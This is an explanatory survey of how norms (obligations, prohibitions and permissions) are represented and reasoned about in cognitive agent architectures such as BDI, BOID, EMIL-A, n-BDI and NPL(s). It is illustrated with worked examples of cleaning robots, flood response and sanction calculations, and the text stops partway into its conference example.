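# Normative Behaviour in Cognitive Agent Architectures: How Norms Act on Goals, Plans and Policies

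## Agent architectures, the structures that produce behaviour, and norms

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings, pursues goals and acts without a person directing each step. Norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions, such as a traffic law, a house rule or the custom of queuing. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) define their field as the intersection of normative systems and multiagent systems. Much of the work in this field concerns whole societies of agents. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues object that such work leaves out the mechanisms an individual agent uses to reason about norms and change its behaviour in response.

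How a norm affects an agent depends on how the agent produces behaviour. A norm can change the goals the agent adopts, the plans it carries out, or its policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state the agent can be in.

### The architecture and the knowledge that runs on it

An agent architecture specifies an agent's modules, the data each module holds, and the control loop that connects them. The control loop is the sequence of operations the agent repeats as it perceives and acts. The architecture does not include what the agent knows about a particular job. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes architectures of this kind as computational infrastructure that supports the knowledge and processing of agents built on them. The same architecture can therefore run a kitchen robot or an air-traffic system, depending on the knowledge its designers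 give it.

In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson uses "architecture" more broadly to mean a design methodology, a body of knowledge about how to build an agent. She thinks this view better explains how architectures evolve over the years or how designers combine two of them. This is a fair point about the history of the field, but the narrower sense is more useful for working out where a norm takes effect, because that requires knowing which module reads the norm and when.

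In a cognitive architecture, the modules stand for mental functions or states such as memory, belief and intention. Two prominent general architectures are Soar, which according to Laird is primarily aimed at building general AI agents, and ACT-R, which he says is primarily aimed at modelling human behaviour. ACT-R stores explicit facts in a declarative memory and the rules for processing them in a procedural memory. According to *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018), a central system of IF-THEN rules connects its modules. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, all have a small number of task-independent modules, a short-term working memory through which the modules communicate, and a cycle of roughly 50 milliseconds that selects actions one after another. Complex behaviour comes from a series of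 these cycles, without a separate planning module.

If a designer added a norm to such a system as one more IF-THEN rule, without changing the architecture, the agent would follow it but have no record that it is a norm. The agent therefore could not weigh it against another norm or notice that it has lapsed. Dignum, Morley and colleagues give two reasons against hardwiring norms in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*. Changing circumstances make norms obsolete, and an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. Both reasons favour storing norms as data that the agent can inspect.

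### One cycle of a BDI agent

Many normative architectures extend the BDI model, which gives an agent explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff argue for these three components using the example of a system that schedules aircraft landings. No single sensor reading covers the whole wind field, so the system must store and update information about its environment, which makes up its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, which may be incompatible, such as landing a certain flight at a certain time and landing as many aircraft as possible.

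The case for intentions is less obvious. A system that recalculates the best course of action at every step may still be calculating when the wind changes again. If it never recalculates, it may carry out a landing sequence that a change in the wind has already made unworkable. Storing the chosen course as an intention lets the system follow it by default and reconsider only after a significant change. The designer decides how firmly the system keeps to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff's "blindly committed" agent rejects any change of belief or desire that would conflict with its commitments, whereas their "single-minded" agent accepts the new belief and drops the commitment.

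Here, a goal is a state of the world that the agent has chosen to bring about, and an intention is a goal or plan it has committed to. An agent can have many desires at once and need not act on all of them.

Meneguzzi and colleagues write a BDI agent as a tuple ⟨Ag, Ev, Bel, Plib, Int⟩. Ag is the agent's name, Ev a queue of events, Bel its beliefs, Plib its plan library and Int its intentions. An event records that the agent has gained or lost a belief, taken up or dropped a goal, or needs to test whether it believes something. A plan is itself a tuple ⟨t, c, bd⟩: a trigger t, which is the event the plan responds to; a context condition c, which must hold according to the agent's beliefs; and a body bd, a sequence of steps, each of them either an action or the trigger of a further plan. Their example comes from an assistant to an emergency team during a flood:

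- Trigger: +level(X, medium), the new belief that the flood level in area X is medium.
- Context condition: high_risk(X) ∧ ¬high_risk(Y) ∧ ¬high_risk(Z) ∧ (Y < Z). Area X is high-risk, for instance because it contains a hospital, and Y and Z are two different areas that are not.
- Body: isolate(X), evacuate(X, Y), deploy(Z, X). Close off area X, move its people to Y, and send emergency services from Z.

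The capital letters are variables. The plan library holds plans with unfilled variables, and the agent creates a plan instance by filling them in for the current situation. Suppose area 2 is high-risk, areas 4, 5 and 7 are not, and the water is rising. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. Perceive. The agent reads its sensors, which show a medium flood level in area 2.
2. Update beliefs. It adds level(2, medium) to its beliefs, and this addition joins the event queue as an event.
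3. Generate options. It takes the event from the queue, looks up the plans with a matching trigger, and keeps those whose context condition its beliefs satisfy. The flood plan alone gives three instances, since Y and Z can be 4 and 5, 4 and 7, or 5 and 7.
4. Select a goal. If the agent could achieve several of its desires, a valuation function picks the ones to pursue.
5. Select a plan. The agent chooses among the instances, by a fixed strategy or by meta-plans (plans for choosing plans), and adds its choice to its intentions.
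6. Act. It executes a step of an intention, collects new events, drops whatever it has achieved or now believes impossible, and starts again.

Working interpreters do not always separate steps 4 and 5. In the loop that Dignum and colleagues take as standard, the option generator goes directly from an event to the plans for it. A belief triggers the flood plan, and the agent's data do not include the goal of getting people to safety. A norm module that filters goals therefore has nothing to filter in such an agent.

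### Policies and Q-values

An agent can also work without plans. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines the policy of such an agent as a function π: S → Act, from the set of states S to the set of actions Act. A state is the situation as the agent perceives it, whether as a list of facts or the pixels of an image.

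The agent compares actions by estimating their Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. It is an expectation because outcomes can be uncertain. In a small example of Alcaraz's, an action has a 95% chance of leaving the agent in the same state and a 5% chance of moving it to another. Once the Q-values are accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Norm-guided reinforcement learning builds on the idea that a Q-value can also count expected violations instead of reward.

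A policy need not contain any explicit goal or reason. The reward encodes the designer's purpose, and the agent may learn only a table or network of numbers. Alcaraz points out that learned behaviour works well in complex environments, but there is no guarantee of what the agent has learned. Explicit reasoning about norms is easier to inspect but often works poorly when environments are large and the consequences of an action are unclear.

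### One behaviour, changed in three places

A cleaning robot works in a block of flats whose house rules forbid noise after ten in the evening. At eleven, someone spills a bowl of cereal on the kitchen floor. If the rule had no effect on its behaviour, the robot would adopt the goal of a clean floor, choose its vacuuming plan, and run the motor at full power.

The designer can let the norm act on the goal, so that the robot does not adopt the goal until morning. The norm can instead act on the plan, so that the robot keeps the goal but sweeps with a brush. Or it can act on the policy that controls the motor, so that the robot chooses a quiet action at each step and vacuums at the lowest setting.

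The neighbours sleep in all three cases, but the designs have different drawbacks. Dropping the goal leaves cereal on the floor overnight, even though the robot could have removed it quietly. Changing the plan works only if the library contains a sweeping plan and the robot can tell in advance that vacuuming is loud. Controlling individual actions requires no alternative plan, but it does require a noise estimate for every action in every state, and the robot may spend an hour vacuuming with weak suction when it would have done better to postpone the goal. Existing architectures also differ in where norms act. BOID brings obligations into the choice of goals, ν-BDI (the system of Meneguzzi and colleagues) checks plan instances, and norm-guided reinforcement learning acts on the policy.

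### What a norm contains

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, writes O p for "p is obligatory", F p for "p is forbidden" and P p for "p is permitted". Each of the three can be defined from either of the others:

- F p ↔ O ¬p: forbidding something is the same as obliging the agent not to do it.
- O p ↔ F ¬p: an obligation is a prohibition on failing to do something.
- P p ↔ ¬O ¬p: something is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it.
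- O p ↔ ¬P ¬p: something is obligatory if its omission is not permitted.

On these definitions, a permission is only the absence of a contrary obligation. Issuing a permission is still useful in practice because it makes an exception to a more general norm.

Most norms are conditional. Alcaraz writes O(p | q) for an obligation that p if q, and the norm is active when q follows from what the agent knows. The flood example has two such norms. One forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area and expires once the area is safe. The other obliges the agent to send emergency services from a nearby area to a high-risk one until the risk there is low. The first norm shows why the difference between a plan and a plan instance matters, because the same evacuation plan complies if the agent replaces Y with area 4 and area 4 is safe, but not if the agent replaces Y with an unsafe area.

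A norm does not always expire when the condition that triggered it ends. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast the ban on smoking in a public building, which holds only while one is inside, with the duty to pay compensation for damage, which persists after the damaging act until some later event ends it. An agent that only rechecks the condition at each cycle would handle the smoking ban correctly but drop the duty to compensate too early. Norms also differ in their source. *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999), an earlier proposal based on the BDI model, sorts them into private, contract and convention levels.

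The norms so far have been regulative, meaning that they make behaviour obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Constitutive norms define what something is, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person is not the shop's manager. An agent needs such norms because its sensors do not detect theft or noise. The cleaning robot can measure decibels, but it needs a constitutive norm, such as "anything above 45 decibels counts as noise in this building at night", to connect the measurement to the house rule.

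An act can break a regulative norm and still be valid under constitutive norms. In an example from Andrighetto and colleagues' volume, a church forbids a priest to marry a couple when only one of them belongs to its religion, unless they promise to bring up their children in it. If he performs the ceremony without that promise, he has broken a regulative norm and may face a penalty, but the couple are still married under the church's constitutive norms.

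Exceptions affect what counts as a violation. Suppose a general obligation O p and a permission P(¬p | q) are both in place, and q holds. On one reading, an agent that fails to bring about p still commits a violation, though in a less than ideal world. On the other, which Alcaraz adopts, q creates an exception that defeats the obligation, so the agent commits no violation. For example, if house rules require quiet at night but permit noise in emergencies, a robot that pumps out water from a burst pipe at midnight does not comply with the quiet rule, but it does not violate it either. On this reading, a violation is a failure to comply with an active norm to which no exception applies.

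Andrighetto and colleagues list the principles lawyers use to rank norms that directly conflict: the more specific rule takes priority over the more general one, the rule from a higher authority over the one from a lower authority, and the later rule over the earlier one. These principles can themselves conflict, for example when the later rule is also the more general one.

### Regimentation, sanctions and the case for norms that agents can violate

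Regimentation makes it impossible for an agent to violate a norm, while enforcement leaves violation possible but attaches consequences to it. Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate the difference with public transport. A passenger can board a train without a ticket and risk a fine from an inspector, whereas the gate at a metro station stops anyone without a ticket. They concede that the gate is not pure regimentation, since a determined passenger could break it.

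Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions, they argue, because an environment can block an action but cannot make an autonomous agent perform one. This is true for someone who controls only the environment, but the agent's designer can build the agent so that the obligatory action is its only option. Whether to do so is therefore a design choice.

Enforcement has weaknesses of its own. According to Dignum and colleagues, a self-interested agent meets an obligation when the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the size of the punishment, exceeds what the agent loses by complying. Detection may be too rare to meet this condition, or agents may find ways to block the sanction. Andrighetto and colleagues add that a fine can increase violations by destroying the moral incentive to comply. Dignum and colleagues also consider the calculation incomplete, since a decent society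 has a norm that one should meet one's obligations.

Although regimentation is much more reliable, Andrighetto and colleagues give two reasons why a designer might want an alternative. The practical reason is that a specification that rules out illegal behaviour cannot also prescribe what should happen if such behaviour occurs after all. The conceptual reason is that a genuine norm must be open to violation, just as it makes no sense to forbid a contradiction. The conceptual reason seems weaker, because it settles how to use the word "norm" but not what anyone should build. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) observe that existing systems tend either to make prohibited actions unavailable or to give the agent rules it must follow. They argue for agents that can reason about norms and justify violating them as well as complying with them.

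Dignum and colleagues argue from autonomy that norms cannot work as a simple filter on an agent's possible goals, because an agent with such a filter would obey whenever obedience was feasible. They want obedience to be a motivated decision, in which the agent considers the norm together with its other obligations and its goals. This argument will not persuade a designer who wants an agent that always obeys, but their example is more persuasive. An academic department has a norm that its members attend the weekly seminar, and today one of them is obliged to make a telephone call at the same hour. A filter cannot satisfy both norms, so it would either block every option or follow whichever norm the programmer happened to put first. The agent therefore needs some way to decide which norm takes priority. It also needs this when the designer has failed to foresee an exception, which is likely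 for any long list of norms.

In Dignum and colleagues' architecture, a norm enters the loop as an event. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, the interpreter posts a "deontic event" on the queue, and the agent looks for a plan whose trigger matches it, as it would for any other event. The obvious plan is to do what the obligation requires, but the loop does not guarantee that the agent has this plan. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country.

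## How an agent recognises a norm and decides whether to comply

The deontic event in Dignum and colleagues' architecture can occur only if the agent already holds the norm. A cleaning robot new to a block of flats does not yet hold the house rules, such as the ban on noise. Before the ban can change its goals, plans or policy, the robot has to find out about the ban, store it in a form it can reason with, and notice when it applies.

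*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* (Criado, Argente and colleagues) divides the process into four steps. The agent first acquires a norm by recognising that it is in force. It then accepts or rejects the norm, and may reject one that most other agents consider unimportant. Next it judges whether the norm is relevant to its own situation, and finally it decides whether to obey. An agent can fail to comply at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. For example, a heavier fine won't change the behaviour of an agent that has never recognised the norm.

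### Abstract norms and norm instances

In Criado, Argente and colleagues' *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, the agent stores an abstract norm as a tuple ⟨D, A, E, C, S, R⟩. D is the type of norm, A is the condition that activates it, and E is the condition that ends it. C is what the agent must bring about or avoid, S is the sanction for violating the norm, and R is the reward for fulfilling it. When the agent believes that A holds, it fills in the norm's variables to create a norm instance, much as it creates a plan instance from its plan library.

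The fire-rescue example in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty* also specifies the role the norm applies to. The norm obliges anyone in the role of firefighter to abort rescue R once R is risky, and it expires when the fire is out. It carries no sanction or reward. If the rescue at a gatehouse becomes risky, the firefighter agent creates an instance of the norm that obliges it to abort that rescue. Keeping the abstract norm separate from its instances lets an agent hold a norm that is in force but not active. For example, at noon the cleaning robot still holds the rule about noise after ten, but has no instance of it.

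### Norms that an agent can break on purpose

The deliberative normative agent, a 1999 design, holds norms as explicit objects that agents can communicate to one another and adopt. An adopted norm works as a meta-goal, a goal about the agent's own reasoning. It can influence which goals and plans the agent generates and which of them it selects. The cleaning robot might adopt the house rule as a meta-goal of avoiding noisy plans after ten, which it would apply when comparing the vacuum cleaner with the brush.

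Making norms explicit lets an agent violate one deliberately and intelligently. If the robot detects smoke at midnight and the house rules contain no exception for alarms, it can weigh the rule against the residents' safety and sound the alarm. However, it could also decide to vacuum at midnight because it has fallen behind schedule, so it still needs a good criterion for when to violate a norm.

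### Recognition and salience in EMIL-A

An agent may need a norm that nobody has programmed or announced. EMIL-A ("Emergence in the Loop Architecture") is a BDI architecture for simulating how norms arise and spread among agents. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2009) observe that researchers usually regard norms either as regular behaviour or as obligations issued by an authority. They instead define a norm as a prescriptive command that agents recognise, represent and reason about. In their view, a norm emerges in a society only to the extent that it also "immerges" in its members' minds.

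Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe EMIL-A's modules for recognition, adoption, compliance and enforcement.

The recognition module turns what the agent observes into a mental representation of a norm. The difficulty is telling a norm from a mere regularity, and *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) opens with this question. The robot has no reason to think that residents must leave the building at eight in the morning just because they all do, but it has some evidence of a norm if they lower their voices after ten at night and complain about a neighbour who does not. Evidence can be explicit, such as one agent telling another about a norm, or implicit, such as what others do and what they punish. According to Criado and colleagues, EMIL-A uses both.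 Even apparent punishment needs interpretation, because a neighbour who bangs on the wall at eleven may be objecting to the noise or hanging a picture.

The adoption module tracks a norm's salience, which is how prominent the norm seems within the relevant group and which changes as the agent gains experience. If residents often played loud music at midnight and nobody objected, the robot would have reason to lower the salience of the quiet rule, even if the rule were still on the notice board.

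The compliance module decides whether to follow an adopted norm, and the enforcement module detects other agents' violations and applies sanctions. Bystanders who see a sanction gain evidence that a norm exists, which can lead them to recognise the norm and sanction others in turn. Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues (2007) say in *On the Immergence of Norms* that their normative module allows at least one type of norm innovation as well as conformity. Innovation might happen by accident if an agent mistook a habit for a norm and began to punish exceptions, since other agents could then come to treat the habit as a norm too.

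Accounts of EMIL's compliance module conflict. Criado and colleagues object that EMIL agents obey every norm they recognise without considering their own motivations, whereas Yan and colleagues say the agents decide whether to comply. Criado and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation of how agents discover norms, so their objection may hold only for that simulation, not the whole architecture. The worry is reasonable in either case, because an agent that learns norms from others and obeys all of them will also obey the bad ones.

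### Degrees of belief in a norm: n-BDI

Criado and colleagues' n-BDI architecture is meant for agents that cannot be sure which norms are in force or whether they apply. It has separate contexts for beliefs, desires, intentions and norms, each with its own logic. Bridge rules carry conclusions from one context to another. Every belief, desire and norm has a degree between 0 and 1.

When a norm seems to be active, a bridge rule creates an instance and gives it a degree, which Criado and colleagues interpret as its salience. This is a narrower notion than salience in EMIL-A, since it combines the evidence that the norm is active with the agent's motivation to comply. With equal weights, the formulas are:

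- activation = (β<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>E</sub> + ρ) / 3
- salience = (activation + compliance) / 2

Here β<sub>A</sub> is the agent's certainty that the activating condition holds, β<sub>E</sub> is its certainty that the norm has not expired, and ρ is the degree of the abstract norm, such as the agent's confidence that it is in force. For an egoistic agent, the compliance term is 1 if the agent already desires what the norm requires and 0 otherwise.

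Suppose the cleaning robot is 0.9 certain that it is after ten, 0.9 certain that the quiet rule has not expired, and 0.6 confident that the building has such a rule. Activation is then (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. If the robot wants quiet anyway, the salience of the instance is (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9. If it does not, the salience is 0.4, which is odd because an egoistic agent is supposed to accept only norms that benefit its goals. The agent would need a threshold, or a product in place of the average, to reduce the unwanted norm's salience to zero.

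In the fire-rescue example, three experts rate the salience of the norm on aborting rescues at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8, and the firefighter agent arrives at 0.64, above the average of 0.58. The agent believes to degree 0.5 that the situation is risky. The resulting norm instance has a degree of 0.32, which is consistent with multiplying the two values (0.64 × 0.5). The agent also believes that it has a 50% chance of surviving if it aborts and a 25% chance of saving one more victim if it continues, and it values both outcomes equally. These two chances favour aborting, but a full comparison would also need the agent's chance of surviving if it continues.

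#### Conflicts between norms

An n-BDI agent does not act on every instance it creates. It looks for the most coherent combination of beliefs and norms, using the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. The beliefs and norms are nodes in a graph, where positively weighted links join nodes that support each other and negatively weighted links join nodes that clash. The agent accepts some nodes and rejects the rest so as to maximise the total weight of the links it satisfies. It satisfies a positive link by accepting both nodes or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other.

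If one norm obliges an action and another forbids it, the clash has the value −min(ρ<sub>O</sub>, ρ<sub>F</sub>), where ρ<sub>O</sub> and ρ<sub>F</sub> are the degrees of the obligation and the prohibition. With degrees of 0.7 and 0.5, this is −0.5. If the second norm instead permits the agent not to act, the value is 1 − (ρ<sub>O</sub> + ρ<sub>P</sub>), where ρ<sub>P</sub> is the degree of the permission, or −0.2 for the same degrees. Lowering the permission's degree to 0.2 gives +0.1, which is not a clash, so an exception the agent is unsure about does not conflict with a well-supported obligation.

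These formulas cover norms about the same action or state. In the earlier example, the academic's obligations to attend a seminar and make a telephone call at the same hour concern different actions. The agent would have to infer that attending the seminar rules out the call before it could treat the obligations as conflicting.

Coherence also lets the agent drop expired norms, which the bridge rules cannot do because they can only add norm instances. As the agent becomes more certain that the expiry condition holds, it becomes less certain that the norm is still in force, and at some point the most coherent split excludes the instance.

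#### From norms to desires

The agent turns each obligation it accepts into a desire. It raises its desire for the required state to the obligation's salience, ρ, unless the desire was already stronger. It then lowers any aversion to that state so that desire and aversion add up to at most 1. Suppose the robot has no desire for quiet and an aversion of 0.7, because quiet delays its cleaning. An obligation with salience 0.4 leaves it with a desire of 0.4 and an aversion of 0.6. Prohibitions work the other way round, by strengthening aversions. Permissions create no desires and only weaken the case for other norms.

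In n-BDI, a norm affects behaviour through the agent's desires, which influence which plans it chooses. The outcome depends heavily on the weights in the formulas. In earlier versions of the architecture, the designer fixed these weights in advance, and Criado and colleagues acknowledge that the agent therefore cannot adapt them to a changing environment.

### Complying when a violation may bring a fine

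A self-interested agent can decide by comparing expected utilities, which are the values of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Yan and colleagues describe a design of this kind by Fagundes and colleagues. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model that specifies an agent's possible states and actions, the probabilities of each action's results, and the rewards. Enforcers observe the agents imperfectly and penalise only the violations they detect.

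Suppose a violation gains the agent 30 more than compliance would, the fine is 100, and the probability of detection is p. Taking compliance as zero:

- expected utility of complying = 0
- expected utility of violating = 30 − 100p

Violating and complying are worth the same to the agent when the probability of detection, p, is 0.3. At a detection rate of 20%, violating is worth 10, so the agent violates. At 50%, it is worth −20, so the agent complies. Dignum and colleagues attributed this calculation to self-interested agents, and the numbers here are added as an example.

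The threshold depends on the sanction. The formula above assumes that the agent keeps its gain when caught. If the enforcers confiscate the gain as well, the expected utility of violating becomes 30(1 − p) − 100p, and the agent complies once p exceeds about 0.23. If they let the agent keep the gain but raise the fine to 300, a detection rate just above 10% is enough. The agent also acts on its own estimate of p, so an enforcer who catches half of all violations may still fail to deter an agent that thinks the figure is 10%.

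In a Markov decision process, the agent also considers later states. A violation might close off or open up a profitable opportunity later, so the agent weighs this effect along with the fine. A norm with a reliable sanction can therefore change the agent's policy even if the agent doesn't value the norm itself. If p, the probability of a sanction, is zero, the sanction gives the agent no reason to comply.

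A designer who finds this unsatisfactory could add a term m for the value the agent places on compliance for its own sake. The agent then complies when 100p + m > 30. With m = 20, a detection rate above 10% is enough, and with m above 30, the agent complies even with no chance of detection. Salience, as EMIL-A measures it, is one plausible source for m, since people often take more notice of a norm that those around them treat as important.

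### How NPL(s) represents sanctions

To make this comparison, an agent needs to know what the sanction is, when it follows and who applies it. Yan and colleagues object that earlier programming languages for norms either express a sanction as another obligation or tie it tightly to a particular norm. Their language, NPL(s), keeps norms and sanction rules separate but lets the programmer link them.

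An obligation in NPL(s) has the form obligation(a, m, g, d), which means that agent a must achieve goal g by deadline d as long as condition m holds. If a achieves g in time, the obligation becomes fulfilled. If the deadline passes first, it becomes unfulfilled, and if m stops holding, it becomes inactive. Each of these final states can trigger a sanction rule, which has its own condition and specifies who is sanctioned and what the sanction is.

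In Yan and colleagues' example, a norm gives an agent called Alice three seconds to achieve a goal once a value exceeds 5. The value is 20 and she misses the deadline. The linked sanction rule applies unless Alice is in an emergency. She is not, so the NPL(s) engine produces the fact that Alice has a fine of 20. This fact, together with a multiplier of 10, activates a second norm, which gives an agent called Bob two seconds to fine her 200. If Bob fails, the sanction under another rule is his removal from the system.

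The emergency clause is part of the sanction rule, not the norm. In an emergency, Alice would not have been fined, but she would still have violated the norm. If the clause were an exception to the norm, she would not have violated it. A self-interested agent may not care about this difference, but it matters to an agent that values compliance and to anyone who later examines the record.

The engine only computes that a sanction is due. An agent, the environment or an organisation has to carry it out, and each may be unreliable. If enforcers detect 35% of violations but apply the fine in only 80% of those cases, the probability that a violation is fined is 0.28. This is just below the threshold of 0.3 in the earlier calculation, so violating the norm is again advantageous.

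Sanctions also need not be fines. Yan and colleagues apply NPL(s) to the control system of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. Valve agents estimate how fast each liquid flows, and unit agents, which run the filling stations, check the resulting levels. When a valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the unit agent makes it adjust its estimate. After three consecutive violations, the unit agent instead starts a self-cleaning procedure, since dried residue may have clogged the valve. These measures repair the cause of the violation and would make sense even for agents that cannot be deterred. The example assumes that agents obey the sanctions, and Yan and colleagues leave trials on the physical plant to future work.

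### Obeying a norm and internalising it

Many normative architectures store obligations separately from desires so that the agent can choose between them. Research on socialisation, the process by which people take on the norms of their society, suggests that this separation is a poor model of human beings. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe a scale that begins with external regulation, where a person obeys only because of rewards and punishments. In introjection, the person obeys partly out of pride and shame. In identification, the person accepts the value behind the norm, and in integration the norm has become part of who they are.

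An obligation that an agent stores apart from its desires reaches introjection at most on this scale. Agent designers tend to call an agent autonomous because it can disregard a norm, which is nearly the opposite of Deci and Ryan's usage, where a person acts autonomously when they have fully accepted the norm as their own. Agents also usually start with a finished set of concepts, whereas children form new moral concepts as they develop moral judgement over years of play and conflict with others.

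Some architectures partly answer this criticism. n-BDI turns norms into desires, and Criado and colleagues cite Deci and Ryan's theory in support, although they call their own treatment simplistic. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto et al., 2010) proposes a model with different degrees of internalisation, which designers could add to architectures such as EMIL-A. An agent built on this model could turn a norm into an automatic response and later regain control over that response. Although neither proposal gives an agent anything like a childhood, both let a norm move from an external demand towards being one of the agent's own goals.

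How much the criticism matters depends on the agent's purpose. It is serious for a simulation meant to explain human societies. For a cleaning robot, full internalisation might even be a disadvantage, because the robot has to keep track of which goals came from the house rules in case the residents change them. n-BDI has this problem on a small scale. Its rules raise the agent's desire when an obligation becomes active, but Criado and colleagues give no rule that restores the old value when the obligation lapses. For an engineer, the ability to regain control, which Andrighetto et al. want, is therefore as important as internalisation.

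### Rules and principles require different agents

The form of a norm also affects what an agent must be able to do. Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2009), in *Agent Architectures for Compliance*, distinguish rule-based norms, which require only that an agent be able to avoid violations, from principle-based norms, which require it to be able to reflect on the consequences of its actions. A robot can follow the rule "Make no noise above 45 decibels after ten" with a microphone and a clock. To follow the principle "Do not disturb your neighbours at night", it has to predict whether a sound will wake someone, which depends on the walls, the neighbours and what else is going on.

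The choice also changes what an outsider needs to know to assess compliance. A log of sound levels would be enough for the rule, but for the principle an assessor would also want to know what the robot expected to happen and why it thought the disturbance acceptable. Burgemeestre and colleagues test their analysis on horizontal monitoring, an approach to auditing companies that the Dutch tax authority had recently introduced.

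A designer could try to avoid the difficulty by translating each principle into rules. However, Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan point out in *Norm emergence in regulatory compliance* that rules need constant amendment as circumstances change. For example, a 45-decibel limit would be too loose for a flat with thin walls and pointlessly strict for an empty building.

The other option is to build an agent that can handle principles, which may not require an entirely new architecture. In *Towards an architecture for self-regulating agents*, Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan examine how to adapt IRMA, a generic BDI architecture, for agents that regulate themselves. n-BDI agents already have one necessary part, graded beliefs about what their actions will cause, such as the firefighter's 50% chance of surviving if it aborts. The n-BDI tuple could store "do not disturb the neighbours" as easily as a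 decibel limit. The hard part would be giving the robot accurate beliefs about what disturbs people.

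## Obligations in the choice of goals

Once an agent has recognised a norm, the norm can affect which goals the agent adopts, before there is any plan to check. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent for this stage. They assume that the agent receives more demands than it can meet, so its main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow, given what it believes and already intends, rather than working out how to reach its goals. The architecture takes its name from its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires.

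### How BOID builds a set of goals

Each component holds conditional rules of the form a → w, where a is the condition and w the conclusion. As a belief rule, "rain → wet streets" means the agent expects wet streets if it rains. An obligation rule means the agent ought to bring about w if a holds, and a desire rule means it wants w in that case. The intention rules record what the agent committed to in earlier rounds. If the condition is "true", the rule always applies. All these rules are defaults, so the agent can hold two with contradictory conclusions. Its observations form a separate set, W, which no rule can override.

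Conflicts can arise within one component or across any combination of them, which gives fifteen kinds. For example, an obligation to be honest can clash with an obligation to be polite, and an intention to visit one's mother-in-law can clash with the belief that the car has broken down. BOID settles such conflicts with a priority function ρ, which gives every rule a different whole number. The agent then builds an extension, a consistent set of beliefs and goals, in four steps:

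1. Put the observations W into the extension.
2. Find the applicable rules. A rule a → w is applicable if the extension contains a but contains neither w nor ¬w.
3. Apply the rule with the lowest ρ, by adding w and everything that follows from it logically.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when no rule is applicable.

The 2001 definition omits the requirement that w is not yet in the extension. Without this requirement, a rule would stay applicable after the agent applied it, so the agent would apply it forever and never reach a rule with a higher number. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) includes the requirement in its definition of a "strictly applicable" rule. It also reverses the numbering so that the highest value goes first, which does not change the results.

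Returning to step 2 creates a feedback loop. After adopting a goal, the agent applies its belief rules again to work out that goal's consequences before it considers the next goal. In Broersen and colleagues' examples, an agent's obligation to help its neighbours may lead to an obligation to tell them it is coming. A desire to go to the dentist may lead to the belief that it will hurt, but not to a desire for pain.

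The finished extension goes to a planner, which chooses actions to achieve the intentions in it. The agent then updates its four sets of rules, observes its surroundings and builds a new extension. Since an extension is only a set of formulas, it contains both the visit to the dentist and the expected pain without labelling either, so the planner needs some other record of which one is the goal. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) presents a revised version of the architecture as part of a project to make the reasoning behind an agent's goals explicit.

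### Why 24 orders become six

Designers usually rank whole components rather than single rules, so that, for example, every obligation rule has a lower number than every desire rule. Four components can be ranked in 24 orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the 6 that put beliefs first, because they want to prevent wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants a holiday but believes it cannot go because it cannot get time off work. Applying its belief rules first blocks the desire, whereas applying the desire first produces an extension that contains both a holiday and no time off.

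Because belief rules are defaults, giving beliefs priority over obligations lets a mere expectation cancel an obligation. Suppose a belief rule predicts that the cleaning robot will make noise tonight because it did so on previous nights. This prediction then blocks the obligation to be quiet. Broersen and colleagues treat a conflict between a belief and an obligation as a sign that a violation has occurred. That is reasonable for facts the agent cannot change, but a designer would have to keep predictions about the agent's own choices out of the belief rules.

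The order of the other three components determines the agent's type, and an agent can have more than one of these properties:

- A social agent puts obligations before desires (BIOD, BOID, BODI).
- A selfish agent puts desires before obligations (BIDO, BDIO, BDOI).
- A stable or "simple-minded" agent puts intentions before both (BIOD, BIDO).
- An open-minded agent puts both before intentions (BODI, BDOI).

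The 2001 list of selfish types leaves out BIDO, although Broersen and colleagues later use it as their example of a selfish agent. Dastani and van der Torre include BIDO among the selfish types. They also use "stable" more broadly, for any agent whose intentions override its desires, so they count BOID as stable too.

A drawback of stable intentions is that a social agent can still violate an obligation. If a BIOD agent intends to go to the cinema and then acquires an obligation to visit its mother at the same time, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider.

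### The conference case

An agent intends to go to a conference and desires a luxury hotel. It also has an obligation not to stay in a luxury hotel if it goes to the conference. Broersen and colleagues list this conflict without running it, but their definitions are enough to work it out. The agent has three rules:

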